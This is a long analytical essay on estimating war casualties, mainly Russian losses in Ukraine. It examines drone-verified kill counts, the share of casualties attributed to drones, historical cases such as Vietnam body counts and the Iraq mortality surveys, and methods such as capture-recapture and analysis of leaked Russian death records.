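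One comparison suggests that the verified count is not a safe minimum. In March 2026 the ministry verified 35,351 Russians killed or seriously wounded by all weapons. The General Staff estimates all Russian losses, whether or not anyone filmed them. razomua.media's *March could be the bloodiest month for the Russian army in 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's running total as 1,266,770 on 1 March, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of March 31, 2026* (2026) gives it as 1,297,670 on 31 March. That is an increase of 30,900 in 30 days, or about 32,000 for the full month, which is lower than the verified count.

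The losses verified on video were about a tenth larger than the General Staff's total, though they should be only part of it. Either the video count contained duplicates and lightly wounded men, or the General Staff, which many readers suspect of exaggerating, missed several thousand casualties. Independent estimates of total losses are too coarse to show which explanation is right for a single month. In January and February, by contrast, the drone counts in ArmyInform were a little over 90% of the General Staff totals that razomua.media reports.

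### The October 2026 surge

On 6 October 2026 Brovdi reported that his force had hit 2,699 Russian infantrymen in the first five days of the month. This was 39.7% more than in the same days of September and 76.5% more than in the same days of August, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone force logs 40% surge in Russian casualties in October* (2026). Brovdi attributed the rise to a hidden Russian mobilisation that was sending more men to the front, but a forecaster could easily read it as drones becoming much more effective.

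The size of the rise depends partly on the days he chose. h.ua gives his force's results for whole months, which can be compared with the ministry's count for all drone units. The last row of the table is the difference between them.

| Russian casualties per day | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned Systems Forces, first five days | 306 | 386 | 540 |
| Unmanned Systems Forces, whole month | 355 | 449 | 542 |
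| All drone units | 953 | 1,091 | 1,113 (to 25 October) |
| All drone units except the Unmanned Systems Forces | 598 | 642 | 571 |

The first days of October were typical of that month, but the first days of August were slow, so comparing whole months cuts the rise from 76.5% to 52.6%. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone forces report record Russian losses* (2026) reports a record 637 hits on 4 October, but that day explains little of the rise. The other four days in the five-day October count averaged about 516 hits, still far above August.

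More attackers would raise the count even if the drones had not improved. But Brovdi's explanation fits the last row badly. If Russia had sent more men to the whole front, Ukraine's other drone units should have hit more of them too, but their daily count was slightly lower in October than in August.

The extra Russians may have gone mainly to places where Brovdi's crews were working. Just over half of the rise since early August came from one sector, between Dobropillia and Pokrovsk in the Donetsk region, where the five-day count went from 664 to 1,268. His force may also have gained crews, or taken over ground from other units, which would move casualties from their counts to his without adding any. Or his crews may have improved. The comparison is rough, since the ministry says it counts only severe wounds and Brovdi's figures may include lighter ones.

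The Post noted that Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter because there is less natural cover. The count kept climbing through autumn, passing 20,000 in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). October 2025 would therefore be a fairer baseline than August 2026. A change in point values is harder to rule out. Nothing published shows a new rate for infantry between August and October, but the values are classified, so outsiders might not hear of one.

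Dividing casualties by missions would come closer to measuring effectiveness. In October the Unmanned Systems Forces flew about 151,500 strike missions and reported 16,796 casualties, or 11 for every 100 missions. A ratio of about 11 in August would mean the crews had since flown more missions, while a ratio of 7 would mean they had got better or had easier targets.

### The body count in Vietnam

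The United States had a well-documented version of this problem in Vietnam. With no front line to measure, its commanders judged progress largely by the "body count", the number of enemy dead that units reported. Officers' careers depended partly on these counts. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general and political scientist, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in the war, and 61% said the counts were often inflated.

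A second record can expose a bad count. For example, between December 1968 and May 1969 the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing nearly 10,900 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta, but it captured only about 750 weapons. The division's defenders said that helicopters had killed many of the fighters at night, and that the fighters' weapons had sunk in canals and rice fields. The Army's inspector general later concluded that civilian casualties might have been between 5,000 and 7,000.

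Guenter Lewy, in *America in Vietnam* (1978), started from the official total of about 950,000 enemy dead. He subtracted 30% to correct for inflated counts, as Defense Department officials thought necessary, then assumed that a third of the remainder were civilians, which left about 444,000 fighters. But the official total may not have been too high. In 1995 Vietnam's government announced that 1.1 million communist fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. That figure covers a longer period, so the comparison is rough, but American units never counted men who died of disease or under bombing far from any patrol. In the formula above, both *f* and *c* were bad, and the errors partly cancelled.

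Ukraine checks reported kills with two videos and an analyst in Kyiv. That is much stronger evidence than a company commander's radio report, and a wholly invented kill would be far harder to get accepted.

The purpose of the count is more worrying, because it closely resembles that of the American count in Vietnam. US commanders sought the "crossover point", when the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. In April 1967 General William Westmoreland told President Johnson that US forces appeared to have reached it in all but the two northernmost provinces of South Vietnam, according to the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's internal history of the war. Nine months later the communists launched the Tet Offensive across the country. President Zelenskyy set a similar threshold in January 2026, when he said that about 50,000 Russian losses a month would exceed the reinforcements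 Russia could send. The ministry now announces each month whether losses have outpaced replacements, using the verified count as the loss figure.

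## Checking what share of casualties drones cause

The drone share of Russian losses usually comes from dividing the Defence Ministry's video count by the General Staff's estimate for all weapons. The two offices use different methods, so the share can be badly wrong even when each number looks reasonable.

### The calculation for 2026

For September 2026, Rushton divided 32,739 drone casualties by a total of 46,230 Russians "killed or irrecoverably wounded", which gives 70.8%. That leaves 13,491 casualties, roughly 450 a day, from artillery, mines, bombs, rifles and everything else.

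The same division can be done for most of the year. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine inflict record russian casualties in October* (2026), Russia lost 381,300 soldiers from January to October, including 42,020 in August and 54,400 in October. Subtracting the losses from June to October leaves 156,500 for January to May, the same as in Taradiuk's figures.

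The published drone count for October stops on the 25th, so total losses have to be estimated for the same period. The General Staff's running total of Russian losses was 1,581,840 on the morning of 27 October, according to h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026), and 1,590,270 on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026). Subtracting the difference from October's 54,400 losses leaves 45,970 for the first 26 days. The 26th is not on the ministry's list of all October days with more than 2,000 losses, so the first 25 days account for between 44,000 and 46,000.

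| Period in 2026 | Russian losses, all weapons | Drone casualties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | 156,500 | 154,274 | 99% |
| June–July | 82,150 | 57,344 | 70% |
| August | 42,020 | 29,554 | 70% |
| September | 46,230 | 32,739 | 71% |
| 1–25 October | 44,000–46,000 | 27,829 | 61–63% |
| January–25 October | 371,000–373,000 | 301,740 | 81% |

The last row averages an implausible 99% with four lower figures. The result is close to the 80% that officials have quoted since 2024, but it doesn't confirm their figure.

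The drone share of casualties is also hard to use as a measure of adoption, because it has fallen even though Ukraine's procurement agency has contracted for 300% more drones in 2026 than in 2025. From September to October, daily drone casualties rose by 2%, while the number left over for other weapons rose from 450 a day to at least 640. Fog and rain may have grounded drones and hidden men from cameras. The ministry published its count two days after the period ended, so late claims may be missing. Or the General Staff's estimate may have risen faster than real losses. The ministry published both series in the same announcement and did not explain the gap.

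November's figures may widen it. The General Staff's total for November was 68,104, a quarter above October's. At October's daily pace, drones would account for only 49% of that. If every drone unit raised its pace by 23%, as Brovdi's Unmanned Systems Forces roughly did, the share would be 60%.

### Correcting for overcounts

Suppose the overcount of a figure is the reported number divided by the true one. An overcount of 1.2 then means that the report is 20% too high, and 0.9 means that it misses a tenth of the real cases. Dividing each reported number by its overcount gives the true number, so

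true share = reported share × (overcount of the total ÷ overcount of the drone part)

For September, starting from 70.8%, the formula gives these results:

| Assumed error | Overcount of the total | Overcount of the drone part | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20% too high | 1.2 | 1.2 | 71% |
| Drone part alone 20% too high | 1.0 | 1.2 | 59% |
| Total alone 30% too high | 1.3 | 1.0 | 92% |
| Total 30% too high, drone part 20% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 77% |
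| Video misses a tenth of drone casualties | 1.0 | 0.9 | 79% |

The 71% share is wrong only if the two offices' counts are off by different proportions. If Ukraine exaggerates both counts in the same proportion, the share stays the same, however large the exaggeration.

The 59% figure holds only if the General Staff reached its total without using the drone count. If it had added up the casualties from each weapon, the total would also include the false drone casualties. Removing them from both numbers would leave 27,283 out of 40,774, or 67%. The General Staff probably did not count this way, at least in the spring, because its total for March was smaller than the ministry's verified count for that month.

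A difference in definition has the same effect as an overcount. The ministry's October graphic labels the total "Dead + Wounded", while the drone count is supposed to cover only the dead and the seriously wounded. If a quarter of September's 46,230 casualties were lightly wounded, drones would have caused 94% of the serious casualties. The true fraction of lightly wounded is unknown outside Ukraine's command.

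The formula can also show that a set of beliefs is impossible, because no share can exceed 100%. Nobody can check the General Staff's estimate of total Russian casualties, while the drone count has film behind it. But if the total for January to May was 30% too high and the drone count was right, drones caused 128% of Russian casualties. A total that was 30% too high therefore requires a drone count at least 28% too high, or about 42% too high if other weapons caused a tenth of the casualties. The General Staff's total must have been close to the truth or too low if the drone count was right.

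If the true share was instead 70% all year, the drone count was about 41% too high relative to the total until the end of May and about right from June to September. Some method or definition would have had to change around 1 June.

This matters for the weaker claim that drones cause more than half of Russian casualties. September's 71% falls below half only if the drone count is more than 42% too high relative to the total. That would be a large error, but the spring figures suggest that a mismatch of about that size has already happened once. September's 71% is therefore weaker support on its own than it looks. The majority claim is still very likely true, since evidence from doctors, front-line visitors and Russian tactics also supports it.

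Dividing by someone else's casualty estimate is a useful check on the drone share. On 18 November the British government put Russian casualties at more than 470,000 so far in 2026, EconoTimes reported. The General Staff's total for the year was then about 420,000, and the ministry credited drones with more than 320,000. Drones' share is about 76% using the Ukrainian total and 68% using the British one. These numbers are all rounded, so the comparison is rough. Britain's figure for October, more than 54,000, is almost the same as Ukraine's, so the disagreement must come from earlier months.

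### What other percentages divide by

People cite several other percentages as if they measured drones' share of casualties. Fedorov's figure of more than 95%, for example, is a share of strikes, most of which do not hit people.

President Zelenskyy's figure of 96% for March 2026 is drones' share of casualties verified on video, which undercounts casualties from artillery. The same count of drone casualties is 6% higher than the General Staff's total for all casualties that month.

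OSW wrote in October 2025 that drones destroyed nearly 85% of enemy military targets on the front line and caused 70 to 80% of casualties. Its source for the 85% is a news article whose headline cites a French general for the claim that FPV drones destroy 80% of targets, and adds that the situation may change. Targets may include vehicles, guns and bunkers, so OSW's target and casualty figures measure different things.

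Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Because their estimate covers equipment, it does not confirm the casualty range.

UN monitors count Ukrainian civilian casualties and sort the weapons that caused them by range. They attributed 34% of civilian casualties in April 2026 to short-range drones, so 34% is a minimum for drones of all kinds that month. In October they attributed 55% of 2,353 civilian casualties to "long-range missiles and drones", which includes both ballistic missiles and propeller-driven attack drones. The 55% cannot be converted into a drone share without the split between missiles and drones.

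| Figure | Date | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | September 2026 | The General Staff's estimate of Russian losses |
| 96% | March 2026 | Russian casualties verified on video |
| Over 95% (Thomas) | September 2026 | Battlefield strikes |
| Nearly 85% (OSW) | October 2025 | Enemy military targets destroyed at the front |
| 60–70% (RUSI) | February 2025 | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed |
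| 34% (UN, short-range drones only) | April 2026 | Ukrainian civilians killed and injured |

The share of strikes and targets attributed to drones also changes for reasons that have little to do with casualties. Verified drone hits were nearly 2.5 times as high in October as in January, according to h.ua, but the daily number of Russian soldiers among them rose by only 17%. Soldiers fell from more than a quarter of drone hits to about 13%. Crews are now hitting far more drones, antennas and vehicles, which will raise the share of targets hit by drones even if the share of casualties drones cause stays the same.

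### What hospitals can show

Hospital records are the obvious check on the video count. The best-known example from Ukraine is a medical facility near Pokrovsk where, according to Beskrestnov, FPV attacks along highways caused 70% of the injuries.

The location explains much of that number. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), the T0515 highway was one of the last two supply routes into the area, and a Ukrainian soldier said drones struck two or three vehicles there every day. The authorities had closed stretches of another highway, the T0514, to civilians because of FPV drones. A clinic beside such roads treats drivers and passengers whom drones have hit. Clinics behind a quieter sector, or one where Russia relies on glide bombs, would see a different mix of injuries. Beskrestnov's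 figure was also made public without a patient count or a range of dates, so the size of the sample and the period it covers are unknown.

The same drones kept other wounded men from reaching the clinic. A soldier fighting near Kostyantynivka said that any vehicle within five kilometres of the front was as "good as finished", and troops near Dobropillia walked up to 14 kilometres to deliver supplies. A badly wounded man in a forward trench might wait days to be evacuated or die there, whichever weapon had hit him.

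Hospitals miss everyone who dies before evacuation, and the effect on the drone share depends on which weapons kill faster. Let *s* be the true drone share of casualties, *d* the fraction of drone casualties who die before reaching a doctor, and *o* the same fraction for all other weapons. Then

hospital share = s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − o)]

If drones cause 60% of casualties, and half of their victims die on the field compared with a quarter of other casualties, drones will account for only 50% of the wounded in hospital. Under the same death rates, a hospital share of 70% would mean that drones cause 78% of all casualties. If drones mostly inflicted light shrapnel wounds and shells killed outright, hospital data would instead overstate the drone share. Commanders say that the proportion of Russian casualties who die has risen sharply, but the hospital data come from Ukrainian hospitals.

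Published medical research does not yet fill the gap. *Pattern of blast injuries. A Systematic Review* (Neubert, Seidelmann and colleagues, 2026) covers 125 studies published up to March 2025. The search found studies on the war in Ukraine, but none met the criteria for inclusion. The review considered only papers in English and German, which excluded Ukrainian-language work, where a case series that breaks down injuries by weapon is most likely to appear.

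Their classification also shows why medical journals are a poor place to look for the share of casualties caused by drones. It sorts the studies into improvised bombs, landmines, terrorist attacks, and multiple or unspecified explosives. The last group covers 24,600 casualties in 37 studies. Surgeons mainly need to know which part of the body is damaged and how badly, and a fragment from a drone-dropped grenade can leave much the same wound as one from a mortar bomb.

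*War's youngest victims*, a study of children treated for war injuries in the Kharkiv region after February 2022, puts every recorded injury in a single category, blast or shelling, because the people collecting the data struggled to tell the two apart. The children were also mostly injured in cities, away from the front, so the study would be weak evidence about soldiers' injuries even with better categories.

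To test the 71% figure, a hospital series would need to list consecutive patients, with dates, from several facilities on different parts of the front, and separate soldiers from civilians. It would record what the patient or his comrades saw and heard, any fragments surgeons removed, and how confident staff were about the weapon. Staff would need the option of recording the weapon as unknown, because a wounded man who saw nothing is likely to blame a drone where drones are overhead all day. Records of the dead from the same units and weeks would correct for soldiers who died before reaching a hospital. The series would measure Ukrainian casualties, which are caused by Russian drones and shells, so the drone share may differ from that among Russian casualties.

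### Which weapon gets the credit

Even with perfect records, drones' share of casualties would be hard to determine, because more than one weapon often contributes to a casualty. Reconnaissance drones, for example, find targets for artillery and missiles. The Institute for the Study of War counted at least seven precise Russian missile strikes between late 2024 and July 2025 in which reconnaissance drones took part. The targets were Ukrainian training grounds and similar sites. The latest strike, on 29 July, killed three soldiers and wounded 18. In a count by weapon, all 21 casualties go under missiles, although the missile crews might have had no target without the drones.

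The opposite also happens, as when a soldier loses a foot to a mine and an FPV drone kills him as he crawls back. Ukraine's verified record will credit the drone, because only the drone crew has film. In practice, the record favours the last weapon filmed hitting a soldier.

In a hypothetical month, a force inflicts 100 casualties in four ways.

| What happened | Casualties |
|---|---|
| A drone struck the soldier, and no other weapon was involved | 50 |
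| A shell struck him after a drone had found him | 20 |
| A mine or shell wounded him, then a drone struck him | 10 |
| Another weapon struck him, and no drone was involved | 20 |

Drones' share of casualties is 50% if each casualty is credited to the weapon that struck first, and 60% if it is credited to the weapon that struck last. The share is 65% if credit is split evenly wherever a drone and another weapon both contributed, and 80% if drones get full credit for every casualty in which they took part. The choice of rule therefore changes the share by up to 30 points, far more than a 20% overcount of drone hits does.

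The officials who quoted 70 to 80% did not say which rule they used. A commander who says that drones cause 80% of losses may well mean that drones were involved in 80% of them, and his figure and the ministry's 71% could both be right. The rule matters even more for claims about AI, because software that spots a soldier in a video feed never fires at him. Its share is zero under the first-weapon and last-weapon rules but could be very large if involvement is enough.

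### What a share says when shells are scarce

People who quote drones' share of casualties usually want to know how much difference drones make. That depends on what would have happened without them, which the share does not measure.

Drones' share of casualties can rise during a shell shortage even if the drones have not improved. If an army's drones cause 500 casualties a day and its other weapons, mostly artillery, cause another 500, the drone share is 50%. If a shell shortage then cuts the other weapons' total to 125, the drone share rises to 80%, although the army now inflicts 625 casualties a day instead of 1,000. OSW notes that Ukrainian drones often make up for a lack of artillery ammunition, so some of the rise in the drone share in Ukraine since 2022 may have come about this way. A forecaster who attributed the whole rise to better drones could therefore overestimate their progress.

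The share also does not show how many fewer casualties an army would inflict without drones. If an army inflicts 1,000 casualties a day, drones might cause 700 of them, or 70%. Without drones, the army would inflict 300 if nothing replaced them and its other weapons worked as well as before. If it spent the drone money on shells and moved the pilots to gun crews, it might inflict 500 or 600, so the drones' contribution would be 500 or 400. But if its guns had relied on drones to find targets, they would also do worse, and the total could fall to 150.

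Some effects of drones never appear in a casualty count. In September 2026, a Ukrainian military spokesman told reporters that drones could now hit almost anything that moved within 20 km of the front and that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults, according to Rushton. Keeping tanks out of assaults may help the defenders more than destroying a few of them would. Ukrainian military sources told OSW that about a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front that once needed dozens of men in trenches. For an army short of soldiers, needing fewer of them could be the largest benefit of drones, but it would not change the share of casualties that drones cause.

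OSW, which reported the 70 to 80% figure, also judged that artillery and anti-tank missiles remain critical for stopping Russian breakthroughs and that drones are unlikely ever to replace them completely. A weapon that causes a tenth of the casualties can still be the one that stops an armoured assault.

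## Estimating total losses and kill ratios from biased reports

An estimate of drones' share of casualties depends on an accurate casualty total. Kill ratios are even more vulnerable to error because they require a total for each army. To avoid relying on general staffs' figures, researchers build their own totals with methods that epidemiologists, demographers and human rights groups developed in earlier wars. Each method misses some deaths, but Russian death records that hackers obtained in autumn 2026 offer a rare chance to check a few of the methods.

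### Adding up reports

The simplest method is to add up the deaths that news outlets, governments and aid organisations report. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish database that many scholars of war use, works this way, and its coders choose the lower number when in doubt.

Tallies miss unreported deaths, which are not a random sample of all deaths. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars*, cite a study of Afghanistan in which international news covered only 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents initiated in 2008. They also asked the Uppsala coders how far the true toll of a recorded event might lie from the number in the database. For an event with one recorded death, the answers imply a true toll about twice as high on average. For 100 recorded deaths, the implied toll is about 30% higher, and above 23,000 the coders think the database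 slightly overstates the toll. These are expert opinions, not measurements, but they suggest that tallies undercount most, in proportion, where soldiers die one or two at a time, as they mostly do under small drones.

Coverage also changes during a war. In Syria, human rights groups documented deaths more fully in areas where they had people, so a rise in recorded deaths could mean only that more observers had arrived. Estimates for past wars can differ widely. Vesco and colleagues report ranges of 25,000 to 329,000 excess deaths for Bosnia and 75,000 to 2.2 million for Cambodia.

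### Listing the dead by name

A list of names is harder to inflate, because each entry is one identifiable person. The list of Russian dead that Mediazona and the BBC keep with volunteers reached 286,000 names on 6 November 2026 (Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine*, 2026). It misses deaths that nobody makes public, and the Kremlin can make it less complete by restricting obituaries, as it urged regional authorities to do in 2023 (The Moscow Times' *47K Russian Troops Killed in Ukraine*, 2023). Trolls and state-affiliated actors have also planted fake entries, including an obituary for "Ilya Moskovtsev" with a doctored photograph of Elon Musk, which the volunteers caught (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 100,000 Russian soldiers confirmed dead in Ukraine war*, 2025).

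The list is a sound minimum but a poor measure of how quickly Russia is losing men. It grew from just over 160,000 names in late January 2026 to 200,000 on 24 February, but Russia did not lose 40,000 men in those four weeks. The list grew because a leak of Russian state data let the volunteers confirm names they already had, as Mediazona's *Four years of war* (2026) explains.

Western analysts estimate total deaths by applying a multiplier to the number of names on the list. In August 2025 the list held about 125,000 names and researchers estimated some 220,000 dead, or 1.76 per name. According to Meduza's *Western analysts say Russia is losing 50,000 soldiers a month* (2026), this multiplier no longer works, because Russian courts have since declared large numbers of missing soldiers dead, which added their names to the open records. Three months after that article, the list held 217,808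 names and the estimated toll to the end of 2025 was 352,000, or 1.62 per name. The newest estimate, about 700,000, includes deaths not yet registered and gives a ratio of about 2.4.

### Surveying households: the dispute over Iraq

Researchers can also survey a random sample of homes, ask who has died and how, and apply the death rate to the whole population. This finds deaths that no journalist or official recorded. The estimate's accuracy depends on how representative the sample is, as the dispute over Iraq's death toll showed.

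*Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, published in The Lancet in October 2006 by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, estimated that about 601,000 Iraqis had died violently between the invasion and July 2006, with a 95% confidence interval of 426,000 to 794,000. Iraqi interviewers had visited 1,849 households in 47 clusters of neighbouring homes. These households reported 300 violent deaths, so each one represented about 2,000 in the country. A car bomb that killed ten people from the surveyed households in one cluster would have added about 20,000 to the estimate.

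The Iraq Family Health Survey, which the Iraqi government ran with the World Health Organization, appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in January 2008. Its interviewers visited 9,345 households in 971 clusters. It estimated 151,000 violent deaths for almost the same period, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000, after the researchers raised the number to allow for deaths that families did not mention. The Lancet figure was four times as high, and the two ranges do not overlap.

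A confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, but not for bias in how homes are chosen. According to the Lancet article, interviewers picked a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, then a house on that street, and went from there to neighbouring homes. Neil Johnson, Michael Spagat and colleagues argued in *Bias in Epidemiological Studies of Conflict Mortality* (2008) that this left out homes far from main streets. Car bombs, patrols and crowded markets are mostly on main streets, so people living near those streets were more likely to die.

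Suppose a quarter of a city's people live near main streets and die violently at a rate of 9 per 1,000, while everyone else dies violently at a rate of 1 per 1,000. The true citywide rate is 3 per 1,000, but a survey that reaches only people near main streets finds 9. Johnson and colleagues thought an error of about a factor of three was plausible for the Lancet survey. The clinic beside the highways near Pokrovsk has the same problem.

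Burnham's team replied that the article had shortened its description of the method, and that interviewers had also included streets that did not cross a main road. In *Ethical and Data-Integrity Problems in the Second Lancet Survey of Mortality in Iraq* (2010), Spagat objected that the team had never disclosed its full sampling design, and he presented patterns in the data that he took as signs of fabrication. Johns Hopkins had checked the original forms in 2009 and found only minor copying errors, although it disciplined Burnham because interviewers had recorded names, which broke the study's rules. That check makes it unlikely that anyone altered the numbers in Baltimore, but it is weaker evidence about how the interviews in Iraq were conducted.

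The Lancet team had fair criticisms of the rival survey. Its interviewers worked for the government, and a family might well hide a violent death from a government employee when militias had ties to ministries. It also skipped 115 clusters as too dangerous and filled the gap using Iraq Body Count, a tally of press reports, so it shared some of that tally's blind spots. Still, it had 20 times as many clusters, which made its estimate much less dependent on a few unusually violent streets. The true number was probably closer to 151,000 than to 601,000, but possibly well above 151,000.

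### Comparing deaths with a normal year

Excess mortality is the number of deaths above what a population would have had without the war. Analysts estimate expected deaths from earlier years and subtract them from registered deaths.

In 2024, the Russian outlet Important Stories used excess deaths among men aged 20 to 49 to estimate more than 71,000 war deaths, according to *New Mortality Report Shows Russian War Deaths In Ukraine Exceed 71,000*. The outlet thought this was too low because many soldiers were prisoners or migrants, whom official data do not always reflect. The estimate also depends on which year is treated as normal, and the pandemic made two recent years unsuitable.

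The method also needs a state that publishes its statistics. According to Shukiurov's *Rosstat leaks* (2026), nobody has been able to calculate Russian death rates from public data since 2024, and Russia restricted the data partly to stop outsiders from estimating war losses. While the data were available, the method's results agreed well with those of Meduza and Mediazona, which used inheritance cases and a list of names to put the Russian death toll after two years of war at 75,000 (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Researchers put Russian death toll in Ukraine at over 160,000*, 2025).

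### Matching two lists

Two incomplete lists can show how many people are on neither. The technique is called capture–recapture, after the biologists who mark a catch of fish, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If list A has *a* names, list B has *b* names and *m* names are on both, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

The reasoning is that list A should contain the same fraction of list B as of all the dead. If A has 500 names, B has 500 and 340 are on both, A contains 68% of the names on B. If it also contains 68% of all the dead, the total is about 735.

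That holds only if being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. In the hypothetical case below, 1,000 soldiers have died. Half have families who publicise the death, and each list finds 80% of them. The other half have families who stay silent, and each list finds 20% of them.

| Soldiers' families | Dead | List A | List B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
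| Publicise the death | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 | 500 |
| Stay silent | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| All families together | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 340 | 735 |

A single estimate for everyone misses more than a quarter of the dead, because the same people are more likely to appear on both lists. Estimating the deaths in each group separately and adding the results gives the right answer. But the analyst has to know which group each man belongs to, and no grouping can account for men who have no chance of appearing on either list.

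Meduza and Mediazona do something similar, using Russia's Probate Registry, which records inheritance cases, as their second list. They look up the men on the named list in the registry to calculate how likely a dead soldier of each age and social group is to appear there, then use those probabilities to convert inheritance cases into deaths. Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) estimates 261,000 ordinary deaths of Russian men aged 18 to 59 by the end of 2025 this way.

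The other 90,000 or so are men whose deaths the state registered at least 180 days late, often through a court and without a body. The researchers found 52,000 extra inheritance cases of this kind and converted them into deaths at the ordinary rate, although they know less about who these men were. They made a second estimate from court records, in which claims to have someone declared missing or dead exceeded the pre-war level by 86,500 in 2024 and 2025, or by 61,800 after removing every category that might contain duplicates. The researchers chose the upper end. The lower end would have reduced the total by nearly a tenth, to about 323,000.

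### What the leaked records show

On 1 November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, announced that they had broken into Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. They gave journalists anonymous records of almost every death that Russian offices had registered since the start of 2021. The raw files held several versions of most records, and Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes how its staff reduced about 45 million entries to 11,658,178 unique ones. The staff then had to decide which were war deaths.

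Several teams did this separately. Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) compares their results, and the table adds Shukiurov's, produced for the New Eurasian Strategies Centre.

| Team | Registered war deaths | Including deaths not yet registered |
|---|---|---|
| Meduza and Mediazona | 490,000 | 700,000 to more than 720,000 |
| Novaya Gazeta Europe | 490,000 | 670,000 |
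| Important Stories | 474,000, or 499,000 with less clear cases | 611,000, without men declared dead by courts |
| Proekt | 474,000 | None given |
| Shukiurov | More than 490,000 | None given |

The close agreement in the middle column shows that sorting the records differently changes the estimate by about 5%. All the teams used the same records, so their agreement does not test whether those records are accurate. The leaked files do match Rosstat's published totals for 2023 and 2024, its homicide counts for 2021 to 2023, court rulings and the named list, which supports their accuracy. Estimates also depend on which deaths are counted. Silent Crow's first tally of more than 450,000 also counted civilians killed in airstrikes and in Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region, according to The Moscow Times' *New Analysis of Rosstat Leak Puts Russian Military Death Toll at 490K* (2026).

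Some leaks deserve less trust. Meduza's *Counting bodies casting doubts* (2025) reports that Dmitry Treshchanin, a Mediazona editor, doubted Russian loss records released by Ukrainian intelligence, partly because they left out desertions.

The estimates in the last column vary more because they depend on a model. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the share of late registrations has grown sharply since 2024, so counts of the most recent deaths are the least complete. Novaya Gazeta Europe projected future registrations from past delays, which Meduza thinks ignored legal changes that made it easier to declare a man dead. Important Stories left out a category that already has more than 40,000 registered deaths, and including those deaths would bring its total to at least 651,000.

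Mediazona says the files show that its earlier estimates from the Probate Registry were largely accurate or, for missing soldiers, too low. Mediazona is assessing its own work, but list-matching should produce underestimates when many of the dead are on neither list.

The leak also shows that the CSIS estimate of 400,000 to 450,000 Russian deaths by June 2026 is too low. The deadliest month in Shukiurov's data had just over 19,000 deaths, so fewer than 60,000 of the 490,000 deaths registered by the end of September could have occurred from July to September. That leaves at least 430,000 registered deaths in the period CSIS covered, plus any that were not registered.

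### A model of who exaggerates

Lists and registries take months or years to fill. Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, tried to estimate losses from the reports available during the fighting, without assuming that any of them was right. They collected 4,609 claims about both sides' losses in the war's first year, in 21 categories from soldiers to helicopters, and grouped them by who first made each claim.

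The model assumes that each kind of loss has a true daily curve, and that each group of sources reports that curve multiplied by its own constant bias. A bias of 1 means accurate reports, and a bias of 2 means reports of double the true losses. The fitting procedure searches for the curves and biases that together best explain all the claims. Because tank losses and deaths tend to rise together, a well-reported category helps fill gaps in a poorly reported one.

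The model estimated 76,687 Russian and 17,223 Ukrainian military deaths by 23 February 2023, with 95% credible intervals of 38,670 to 139,772 and 6,219 to 39,105. Russian sources reported about 0.3 deaths for every Russian soldier killed (0.1 to 0.5) and 4.3 for every Ukrainian. Ukrainian sources reported nearly twice the true number of Russian deaths, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 3.4, so they may not have exaggerated at all. (Vesco and colleagues later summarised the 0.3 as under-reporting "by 30%". It means that Russia left out 70%.)

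A reported death toll is the true toll multiplied by the source's bias, and the report alone can't separate the two. Suppose one side reports 50 deaths and the other 200. The true toll may be 100, with the first side halving it and the second doubling it. It may also be 50, if the first side is accurate and the second quadruples the toll, or 200, if the second is accurate and the first reports a quarter of the toll. All three fit the reports exactly. Radford and colleagues favour 100 because they assume that biases centre on zero on a logarithmic scale, which means a multiplier of 1. They call this assumption conservative. In *Estimating troop losses on both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war*, Radford, Dai and colleagues say that they start by assuming sources are unbiased and use the data to correct that assumption. But the data can only show how sources differ from one another, so if most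 of them overstate Russian deaths, the model will too.

That worry is serious because 3,858 of the claims, or 84%, came from Ukrainian sources. The model assigns one bias to all Ukrainian claims about the same kind of loss, so they don't override other sources just by being more numerous. But they do shape the estimates of how losses changed over time, so if Ukrainian exaggeration grew or shrank, the estimates would wrongly show a change in the fighting. The data include only 67 reports of Ukrainian deaths, compared with 523 of Russian deaths.

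Later estimates suggest that the model's Russian figure was too high. Meduza and Mediazona put Russian deaths at 47,000 in mid-2023, several months after the model's end date, and later estimated about 20,000 for the whole of 2022. Part of the gap exists because they counted only Russian nationals, as Meduza's *Dead souls and counting* (2026) notes, and so left out men Russia conscripted in occupied Ukraine. Late registrations will also have raised the early numbers a little. If the true figure for February 2023 was nearer 47,000 than 76,687, Ukrainian sources were reporting three times the actual number of Russian deaths, which is still inside the model's interval.

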